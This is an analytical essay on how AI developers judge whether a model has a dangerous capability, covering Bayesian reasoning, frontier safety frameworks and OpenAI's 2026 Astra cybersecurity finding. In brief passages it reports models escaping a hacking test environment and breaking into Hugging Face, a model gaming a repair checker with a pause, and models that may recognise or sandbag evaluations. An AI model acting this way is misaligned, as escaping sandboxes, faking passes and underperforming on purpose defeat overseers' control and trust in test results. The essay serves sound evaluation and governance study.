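# Deciding whether an AI model likely has a capability: wording, statistics, indirect tests and expert judgement

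## What it means to say that a model probably has a capability

AI developers test their most powerful models before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code and can then write, program and operate other software on request. Developers don't build in each ability separately, so even they have to experiment with a finished model to find out what it can do. Developers and governments worry most about a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out offensive hacking, and to automate AI research.

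Tests of an AI model's capabilities seldom give a plain yes or no. The task that worries evaluators is often too dangerous to stage, testing time is short, and a model may perform below its ability in a test. Developers, regulators and outside evaluators therefore say that a model "can" do something, that it "likely can", or that the capability "cannot be ruled out". Decisions about release and safeguards depend on which phrase they choose.

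### Capability, evaluation and threshold

A capability is something a model can do, and most of the difficulty is in defining "can". A harmless example is the ability to repair race conditions unaided. A race condition is a software fault in which two parts of a program run at the same time and change the same data in an unlucky order, so the program fails on some runs but not others. A single attempt may not show whether a model can repair them, because a success might be luck and a failure might be an accident.

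Researchers usually define a capability as a pattern in a model's results. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper, counts a capability as present when E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ. Here m is the score of model M on question q asked with wording p, E is the average over many questions and wordings, and τ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. The result must also hold when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers each task separately and sets a minimum, δ, for the model's probability of success, so that lucky guesses do not count. Both definitions require someone to choose a threshold, which the test data cannot determine. A hospital might want a repair tool that works 95% of the time, while a hobbyist who can check each repair might be happy with 10%.

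Even scoring a model by its average result is a choice. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that we infer capability from a test score rather than measure it directly, because any reading of the score presupposes a theory of what being capable means. Suppose two models each repair 60 faults out of 100, but not the same 60. A simple average rates them equal. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and college tests, can rate them differently, because some faults separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

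An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some field. A capability threshold is a written description of something a model can do, or help someone do, that triggers safeguards once the model meets it. For the running example, it might be "repairs, without human help, at least half of the race conditions in programs of up to ten thousand lines". Real thresholds are less precise. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy such weapons. That wording includes no success rate or list of tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives this abstractness as one reason it is hard to establish that a model has definitively reached a threshold. Evaluators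 cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon, so they test something related, such as whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A finding is the formal decision the evaluators or the developer then reach that the model has met the threshold, has not met it, or may have met it.

The finding has to come before release because some mistakes are hard to undo afterwards. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are already on other people's computers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that attackers who hold the weights are in essentially the same position as the evaluators. Even a finding made just before release can come too late. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,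 published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno recounts OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026 that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Success rate, credence and the chance of harm

"There is a 70% chance that the model can repair race conditions" sounds precise, but people use such a figure for quite different quantities.

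A success rate is the share of attempts at a task in which the model succeeds. It depends on the model and on the tools, time and instructions it gets. Credence is the probability that an evaluator, whether a person or an organization, assigns to the model having the capability, given the evidence. New evidence can change it even if the model stays the same.

Suppose an evaluator has not yet tested a new model, but its resemblance to earlier models gives her a credence of 70% that it meets the threshold. She expects it to repair 80% of faults if it does and 5% if it does not. For her, the chance that the next repair works is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 58%. Both figures differ from the model's success rate, which she thinks is either 80% or 5%. Testing will move her credence towards 0 or 100%, but it will not change the model's success rate.

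The probability of harm depends on more than whether the model has the capability. Attackers exploit some race conditions to break into computers, so a model that understands these faults well might help an intruder. But the intruder also needs a route to the target and enough time before the defenders notice. According to CSIS, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, and how much it does so depends on what the actor already has. For example, a model may help to design an experiment without supplying the materials, and the missing materials matter a good deal to a novice but hardly at all to a state laboratory. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, adds that risk assessment concerns how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is.

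No formula converts a success rate into a probability of harm, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats the conversion as a separate judgement. The estimator takes a test task, imagines a model that can consistently solve that task but nothing harder, and judges how often a particular kind of attacker would complete one step of an attack with that model's help. The estimate starts from the attacker's success rate without the model and allows for the time people lose finding and correcting the model's errors. It is therefore a mistake to infer a high chance of catastrophe from a high test score alone, or to conclude from a low chance of catastrophe that the model lacks the skill.

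### Why successes and failures weigh differently

Suppose a model fixes a fault by finding two conflicting operations and making one wait for the other, and the fault never returns. That single success shows that the model can make such a repair. A hundred failures would not prove that it can't, because they would cover only a few of the possible ways of asking, sets of tools and numbers of attempts. A run of failures can put an upper limit on the success rate under the test conditions, but that limit is always above zero.

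Barnett and Thiergart describe this in terms of bounds, saying that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Their best evidence comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory fault. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation. With weaker elicitation, GPT-4 Turbo had looked nearly harmless on this test.

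A success is evidence of a capability only if it is genuine. A model asked to fix a race condition can insert a short pause that makes the fault rarer without removing it, and a checker that runs the program ten times may not detect the fault. Even a genuine success doesn't establish reliability. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability, but under the averaging definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* it does not. Which view is right depends on the use. If one success would be a disaster, what matters is whether the model can succeed at all, whereas a repair tool needs to succeed reliably.

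Failures can also be evidence about whether a model has a capability. A single failure may come from garbled output or an ambiguous question, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it an observation rather than a diagnosis. Many failures under strong elicitation are stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out what the model can do, though they doubt that current evaluators are. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies to their criticism by proposing that policymakers treat results as lower bounds and keep a conservative margin. That is sensible, but a jump from 5% to 71% suggests that the margin might have to be wide.

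### Four claims about the same model

With these distinctions in hand, four phrases that look like points on one scale turn out to make different kinds of claim.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that would support it for race conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The model succeeds at least some of the time, under some conditions | One repair that a programmer has checked |
| Likely | The evaluator's credence that the model meets the threshold is above one half, or above another stated level | Good results on a test that weaker models usually fail |
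| Shown | The evidence meets a standard of proof that the evaluators set beforehand | Repair of 170 out of 200 faults that the model had never seen |
| Not ruled out | The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model falls short | None at all |

"Not ruled out", in the last row, applies to any model that nobody has tested, so it may reflect worrying results or just too little testing. A developer makes a precautionary finding when it treats a model as over a threshold because the capability has not been ruled out, without claiming to have shown that the model has it. "Possible" and "likely" can also differ. One checked repair in a thousand attempts proves that the model can succeed, but makes it very unlikely that the model repairs half of all faults.

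Ruling a capability in or out means gathering enough evidence to conclude that the model has it or lacks it. We can use probability theory to work out how much a given result supports either conclusion.

### How a test result moves credence

Bayes' rule gives the method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

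odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. A ratio above 1 raises credence that the model has the capability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a credence of 20% that a model meets the race-condition threshold. Models that meet it pass her test 90% of the time, while models that fall short of it still pass 30% of the time, mostly by the trick with the pause. Jo and Wilson borrow terms from educational testing for these two kinds of error, calling a capable test-taker's failure a slip and an incapable one's pass a guess. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and her credence rises to about 43%. If it fails, the ratio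 is 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7, so the odds fall to 1:28, and her credence falls to about 3%.

Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable and 180 of those pass, while 240 of the 800 incapable models pass. Capable models therefore make up 180 of the 420 passes, but only 20 of the 580 failures.

So this test is better at ruling the capability out than at confirming it. After a pass, the evaluator can write "not ruled out", but hardly "likely" and certainly not "shown". To get stronger evidence from a pass, she needs a stricter checker rather than a more capable model. If running each repaired program ten thousand times cut the rate of passing by guessing from 30% to 3%, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise her credence to 88%.

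Here failure is the more informative result, which may seem to contradict the asymmetry. People who write about AI policy disagree on the same point. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart hold that failure alone is not strong evidence of anything. The dispute is about the 90% chance that a capable model would pass. If poor elicitation meant that capable models passed only half the time, a failure would lower credence only from 20% to 15%. Failure on an easy test is therefore reassuring only if there is good reason to think that a capable model would have passed.

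Evaluators can partly measure how often a test detects a capability that a model has. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls for a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a reference model that they know has the capability and record how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost none report the result, and that without it nobody can judge how much a failure shows. The control is imperfect because the model under test may recognise the test and behave differently from the reference model.

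Repeating a test helps less when the same flaw could produce every pass. Two independent passes would raise the evaluator's probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 69%. But if the pause trick gets past the checker once, it will probably do so again, and the second pass then adds almost nothing. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that this holds for scientific claims in general, since positive results that share a shortcut soon stop adding weight.

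The starting credence also matters. A pass raises a credence of 5% to only 14%, but raises one of 50% to 75%. For dangerous capabilities, both the starting credence and the likelihoods are hard to defend, and some reviewers decline to state them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. For each claim, the reviewers considered whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses as a number. They published no ratios, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, and only weak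 support to the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in actual use. The reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. In this field, Bayes' rule seems better at showing which assumption an argument depends on than at producing a precise probability.

The finding also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, not just on credence. An evaluator can declare a capability that is absent (a false alarm) or fail to declare one that is present (a miss), and the two are rarely equally harmful. Kaur derives the cut-off from this difference: if a miss is L times as harmful as a false alarm, release makes sense only when the odds that the model has the dangerous capability are at or below 1 to L. If the capability in the evaluator's test were dangerous, a developer who thinks a miss is ten times as harmful could release the model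 after a single failure, at odds of 1 to 28. A developer who thinks it is a hundred times as harmful would need a second, independent failure, which brings the odds to 1 to 196.

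## How AI developers word capability thresholds, and what they have declared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks, documents in which they promise certain safeguards at certain levels of capability. They describe in words how much a model must be able to do and how sure the company must be that it can. A developer that applied the odds rule strictly would instead publish a cut-off, for instance that it releases a model only when the odds of a dangerous capability are below 1 to 100. The three companies' requirements differ and have changed since 2023.

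### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High capability would make an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical capability would open a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. For a model with a Critical capability, it promises them during development as well, whether or not it plans a release.

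| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, once connected to equipment, makes a threat from start to finish "without human intervention" |
| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

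Hardened systems are those whose owners have added defences. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity joins two conditions with "or", so a model can reach it by finding and exploiting flaws even if it never plans an attack.

"Counterfactual assistance" means uplift, or how much better people do with the model than without it. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for this comparison: the tools available in 2021, before chatbots of this kind came into wide use. If OpenAI instead compared each model with whatever was free online on the day of release, every published model would raise the baseline for the next, and a series of small improvements could greatly increase what novices can do without any one model crossing the threshold.

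OpenAI's wording still leaves gaps. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but doesn't specify whether the model must enable most novices or one in ten thousand, which could still be a lot of people if the model has enough users. The examples in the High threshold for cybersecurity are of automation, so it is unclear how OpenAI would classify a model that made human attackers ten times faster without automating anything. OpenAI also doesn't specify how many hardened systems count as "many", an omission that became important in 2026.

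### How OpenAI reaches a finding

OpenAI first tries to get the model to perform as well as it can. Its testers use the highest settings, their best supporting tools and a version that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use, which agrees with Barnett and Thiergart's view of testing. The company gives no figure for how far above the bound the true capability might be.

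OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, which measure something easier to score than the capability threshold itself. For each test it fixes in advance an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower work can follow, such as expert probing, laboratory studies or assessment by outside evaluators. OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses, but it sets no target for either.

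The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence. According to section 3.3 of the framework, the scores inform the finding, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. A score above the indicative threshold therefore doesn't oblige the group to declare that the model has crossed the capability threshold. The group also recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. People outside the company and its board may supply evidence but have no vote.

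OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The wording about who decides is looser here, since OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

Under the 2025 text, OpenAI's duties depend on how strong the evidence is. OpenAI tests a model if there is a "plausible chance" that it will reach a threshold. If the model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a finding that it has. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, it must take extra precautions during development. But the firm duty to have safeguards ready before release covers models that have reached High. If it is still unclear whether a model has, section 3.3 provides only for more testing.

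OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company meets new AI laws, partly fills that gap. OpenAI writes there that it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. This amounts to a precautionary finding, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin it has used, and doesn't promise to do the same every time. It also accepts that some tests can help rule out a capability even though passing them doesn't establish it, much like the race-condition test with the lenient checker. When it published the document on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

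### Anthropic's move from margins to arguments about risk

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ties thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's tests were at first supposed to leave a sixfold safety margin, or "scaling buffer", so that a model could grow considerably between tests without crossing a threshold unnoticed. According to the policy history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online, the company had found by October 2024 that its tests in one field were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also lacked basic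 elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

Version 2, which took effect that month, replaced the number with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If Anthropic could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

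OpenAI's 2025 text requires somebody to determine that the model has crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic's put the burden of proof on showing that it hadn't. The difference is largest when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for the evaluator whose credence rose to 43% after a model passed her test. If "likely" means more probable than not, that model does not yet appear likely to cross the threshold, so OpenAI's wording would not require work on safeguards to begin. Anthropic's would have required the safeguards themselves, because nobody could claim that a model with a 43% chance of being over the threshold was far below it.

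A rule of this kind becomes harder to apply as models improve, because fewer of them are clearly safe. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

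Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 calls for Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models. Unlike a capability threshold, which concerns only what a model can do, a report on risk can account for who has access to the model and how well the safeguards work. That seems a sensible response to a yes-or-no question that nobody could settle, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to enforce, because a company can defend the same capability as acceptable on several grounds. An April 2026 revision partly addresses this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

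### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind, and Meta's stricter test

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It tests models at intervals, so its Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below those levels to warn that a model may reach one before the next round of tests.

Suppose the real threshold is repairing half of all race conditions, and developers expect models to gain up to 15 percentage points between rounds of testing. The alert should then go off at 35% or lower. Setting off the alert is not the same as meeting the threshold, and Google does not claim that it is. When the alert goes off, Google assesses the model more closely and prepares a response plan, which internal safety councils review. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level but not the level itself.

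This scheme triggers preparation on evidence weaker than "likely", so it produces more false alarms. It also depends on a forecast of how quickly models will improve. If models gain 30 points between rounds, an alert at 35% comes too late. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it could not make that kind of forecast with confidence. Google's lower line relies on the same kind of forecast, though a wide enough margin can make up for a poor one.

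Meta set a more demanding test in the first version of its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025. It reserved its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe. Under that wording, a model with the dangerous skill can still fall short of the level if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, but it treats rival models differently. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but its finding about its own model stays the same. To relax them, it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

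### Precautionary findings in biology

The first well-known precautionary finding came from Anthropic. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, saying it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so, and under the version of its policy then in force, it had little choice but to apply the safeguards. It described the step as precautionary and provisional, and it ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

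OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, although its own rules gave it less reason to. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as High capability in biology. It did the same in August with the main reasoning model in GPT-5, writing that it had "decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability". OpenAI's explanation, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company documents, was that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but chose a "precautionary approach".

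The words "treat as" show that the finding is precautionary, but readers easily miss this. For example, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes OpenAI's June 2025 warning about biology and then reports that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate" High, as if tests had confirmed the warning.

Kaur's odds rule supports such caution when missing a capability would be far more harmful than a false alarm. But outsiders learn little from a precautionary finding, because a model that OpenAI treats as High might have a 20% or a 90% chance of being over the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to spend money finding out which. If it treats several models in a row as High, nobody may ever establish which of them first had the capability.

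### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "we now believe"

OpenAI was similarly cautious in its early cybersecurity findings. Developers often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden tokens. Axios reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By December OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

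OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, a later family of models, High as well. OpenAI said it did not rate the family Critical because the two strongest versions could find flaws and pieces of exploits but, in testing, could not carry out whole attacks on hardened systems by themselves. Readers could at least see from this what kind of success would change the rating.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in the next model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI described the evaluations as preliminary and published no scores.

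As an immediate result, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It also extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent (where it takes actions itself) and planned tests by government agencies and safety organizations.

OpenAI's wording changed slightly on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. OpenAI also wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability", which turned the possibility into a formal determination with duties attached. By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run, though it attributed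 the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to Astra. Monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work needed. A company that accepts such delays and uses this much computing power on monitoring is unlikely to have written "cannot rule out" without meaning it.

OpenAI announced the positive finding on September 1, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." It had gathered three main pieces of evidence alongside the first announcement or after it, and they differ a good deal in strength.

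Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Information about known flaws, sometimes including ways to exploit them, is on the internet, and a model may have learned it in training. A model that remembered the answers could score as well as one that worked them out, so the likelihood ratio of a perfect score might be quite low. OpenAI had the same worry, which it calls contamination.

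It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. These flaws had become public more recently, between June and August 2026 according to the test's title. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family, and needed much less text to do so. Twenty flaws in one piece of software is a small, narrow sample. But during the test Astra also discovered and used two flaws that had not been public, so it can't have memorized published answers to them.

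Experts then led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks that got past the main defences. GPT-5.6 had not achieved this kind of success, which is much closer to the wording of the threshold than a benchmark score is. This seems to be the most important evidence, although OpenAI bases its conclusion on the investigation as a whole.

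The published results clearly show that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in hardened software. They are weaker evidence for the threshold's "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", since OpenAI describes one browser, one operating system and one browser component. OpenAI also doesn't explain how much the experts did during the assessments they led, which bears on whether the model worked "without human intervention". OpenAI is inferring from a few demanding successes that Astra could exploit many systems. This is plausible because the same skills apply to a lot of software, and "We now believe" is accurate wording for such an inference. In the terms of the earlier table, OpenAI showed that Astra could sometimes exploit such flaws and judged it likely that the model met the full description.

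Later results from a related model provide some further evidence. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Luck is unlikely to explain so many finds, but they came from a specialized model working with professionals, so they can't establish how much Astra could do alone.

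OpenAI released the model despite the Critical finding. In the same announcement, it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The finding determined which safeguards OpenAI needed, but the release depended on a separate judgement about whether those safeguards were sufficient.

### What a finding can no longer tell

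On November 17, 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a document reporting its tests of the new models, Astra and Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI determined that both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for speeding up AI research.

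For biology, OpenAI had written of "treating" GPT-5.6 as High, but it now writes that the models "meet" the threshold. Outside testing gives little support for reading this change as a sign of a leap in ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from an organization that specializes in biological risks, found mixed changes relative to earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". SecureBio had access from October 26, including to a version without biological safeguards, and delivered its final report four days before the release. The firmer verb may reflect evidence that accumulated over several models, or only a change in drafting.

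The next level up is also disputed. thezvi doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". He is partly concerned that a model might recognize the tests or hold back on them, in which case slightly lower scores would not be very reassuring. Such doubt could be enough to trigger the safeguards under a rule like Anthropic's version 2, but under OpenAI's rule the finding stays at High.

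OpenAI's cybersecurity scale has no level above Critical. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the model beat the hardest test of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". The result is significant evidence of the model's ability, but it could not change its Critical rating. Once a model reaches the top level, its developer must describe further progress in some other way or write a new threshold.

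### Are the thresholds too easy to reinterpret?

Critics object that thresholds this vague let a company decide after the tests what its promise meant. The Astra case gives this objection some support. In 2025 OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

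On August 18, eleven days after it could no longer rule out Critical capability, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated back to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared that Astra had Critical capability and described the safeguards in the same post. As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version appears to be the latest one published, but OpenAI has changed its practice in the meantime, for example by requiring safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use).

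OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work on Astra during August, which a strict reader could call a breach of its promise to halt. OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt applies to models that have reached Critical, that it did not find that Astra had reached Critical until September 1, and that the safeguards existed by then. The text supports this reading of the duty, because it requires only extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical. But the answer works only because OpenAI also chooses when to make the finding. The expectation of an earlier update does seem to have failed.

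Anthropic has faced the same kind of objection. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may well have been, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion. Anthropic has also revised its capability thresholds. In April 2026 it clarified the one for AI research after readers found that the wording had two meanings, and in May it changed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

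The developers' main reply is that they are still learning how to test for these capabilities and that rigid wording would lock in mistakes. The best example is in Anthropic's review of its first year. The original policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, but Anthropic used tasks it had since come to consider better. It then had to count this as a possible departure from its policy, and concluded that it needed more flexibility. OpenAI argues similarly for holistic judgement, because a score from a flawed test should not decide anything by itself.

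This is a good reason to change a test, but a weaker one for changing a threshold or safeguard shortly before it applies, because better measurement doesn't explain why the promise should change. Anthropic publishes dated revisions alongside the old text, which lets readers see what changed and when, but doesn't stop a company from interpreting unchanged wording in its own favour.

OpenAI has called for outside standards that would leave less to each company's judgement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested common capability limits, with each company having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceed one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)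 reports that they would base the limits on other evaluations and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

A numerical limit on perplexity would remove the argument over what "many" or "meaningful" means, but perplexity is a very indirect measure of potential harm. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do with tools. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that companies' figures are hard to compare. InfoCom adds that the values OpenAI has published so far come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

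## What "likely" means in numbers and in law

OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a capability threshold, but OpenAI doesn't specify how probable that has to be. A natural reading of "likely" is "more likely than not", but another reader could take it to mean 60% or 80%. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did, and several have published scales that assign numbers to such words. The scales disagree with one another, and many readers don't follow them.

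### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a senior planner at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was taken aback because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

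Kent and a colleague tried to fix this with a chart. They first attached odds to eleven expressions, but soon decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and kept only five steps between certainty and impossibility. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and Kent accepted "likely", "we believe" and "we estimate" as synonyms. He kept "possible" off the scale, for important matters whose odds an analyst could not estimate, and he wanted nobody to strengthen or weaken it with an adjective, as in "serious possibility".

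Kent's chart can be used to interpret OpenAI's statements about Astra, although OpenAI has never adopted it. "Cannot rule out" is much like his "possible" used on its own, since it gives no odds. "We now believe" would mean a probability between 63% and 87%.

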